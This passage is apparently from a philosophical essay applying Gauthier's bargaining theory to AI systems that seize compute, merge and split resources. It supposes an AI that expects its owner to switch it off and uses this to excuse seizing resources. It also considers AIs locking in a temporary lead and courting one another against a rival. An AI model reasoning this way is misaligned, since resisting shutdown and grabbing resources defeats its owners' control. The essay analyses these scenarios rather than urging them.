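In one place Gauthier wrote that you may worsen others' situation when necessary to avoid worsening your own. Hubin and Lambeth object that this doesn't require the harm to be proportionate, so a large harm to others could be acceptable if it prevented a small loss. An AI that expected its owner to switch it off could use this exception to excuse almost any seizure of resources. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that Gauthier's principles give people wide freedom to use physical materials but few rights against interference. If so, the starting position may not protect even compute that A acquired innocently.

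Even if the AIs agreed on a baseline, there may be no court to enforce it, and an AI that gained from a seizure has a reason to dispute the records.

One could reply that a rough baseline would still be much better than none. In the two-party example, A might say that it could make 80 alone while B says A could make only 70. That disagreement changes A's share by 5, from 90 to 85, whereas letting B's threat count changes it by 40. Rivals could also agree on a date and use purchase records and power bills to establish who controlled which chips then. The records would miss some old or well-hidden seizures, but rivals could still exclude recent thefts and the use of weapons.

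For enforcement, Gauthier relied on the victims' refusal to cooperate. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about his book, quotes his claim that people whose products you have seized may be forced to accept a deal but won't comply with it voluntarily. He argued that cooperation on such terms tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, historical accident and differences in technology. AIs that foresaw this could commit in advance to bargain only from a starting position that includes nothing seized from others.

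This argument is stronger for societies than for mergers, because a society needs its members to keep complying for years, while the parties to a merger need to comply only until they have handed over their resources and the successor is running. An AI with a temporary technological lead could therefore make its advantage permanent before the resentment Gauthier described had any effect.

Refusal can still work before the merger. In the seizure example, B has a selfish reason to insist on returning the company's chips, because B's own share would rise from 16.7 to 33.3. But A and C together have 70 units and can run the project without B. C's share is 16.7 whether or not the company gets its chips back, so A could win C over by offering it slightly more.
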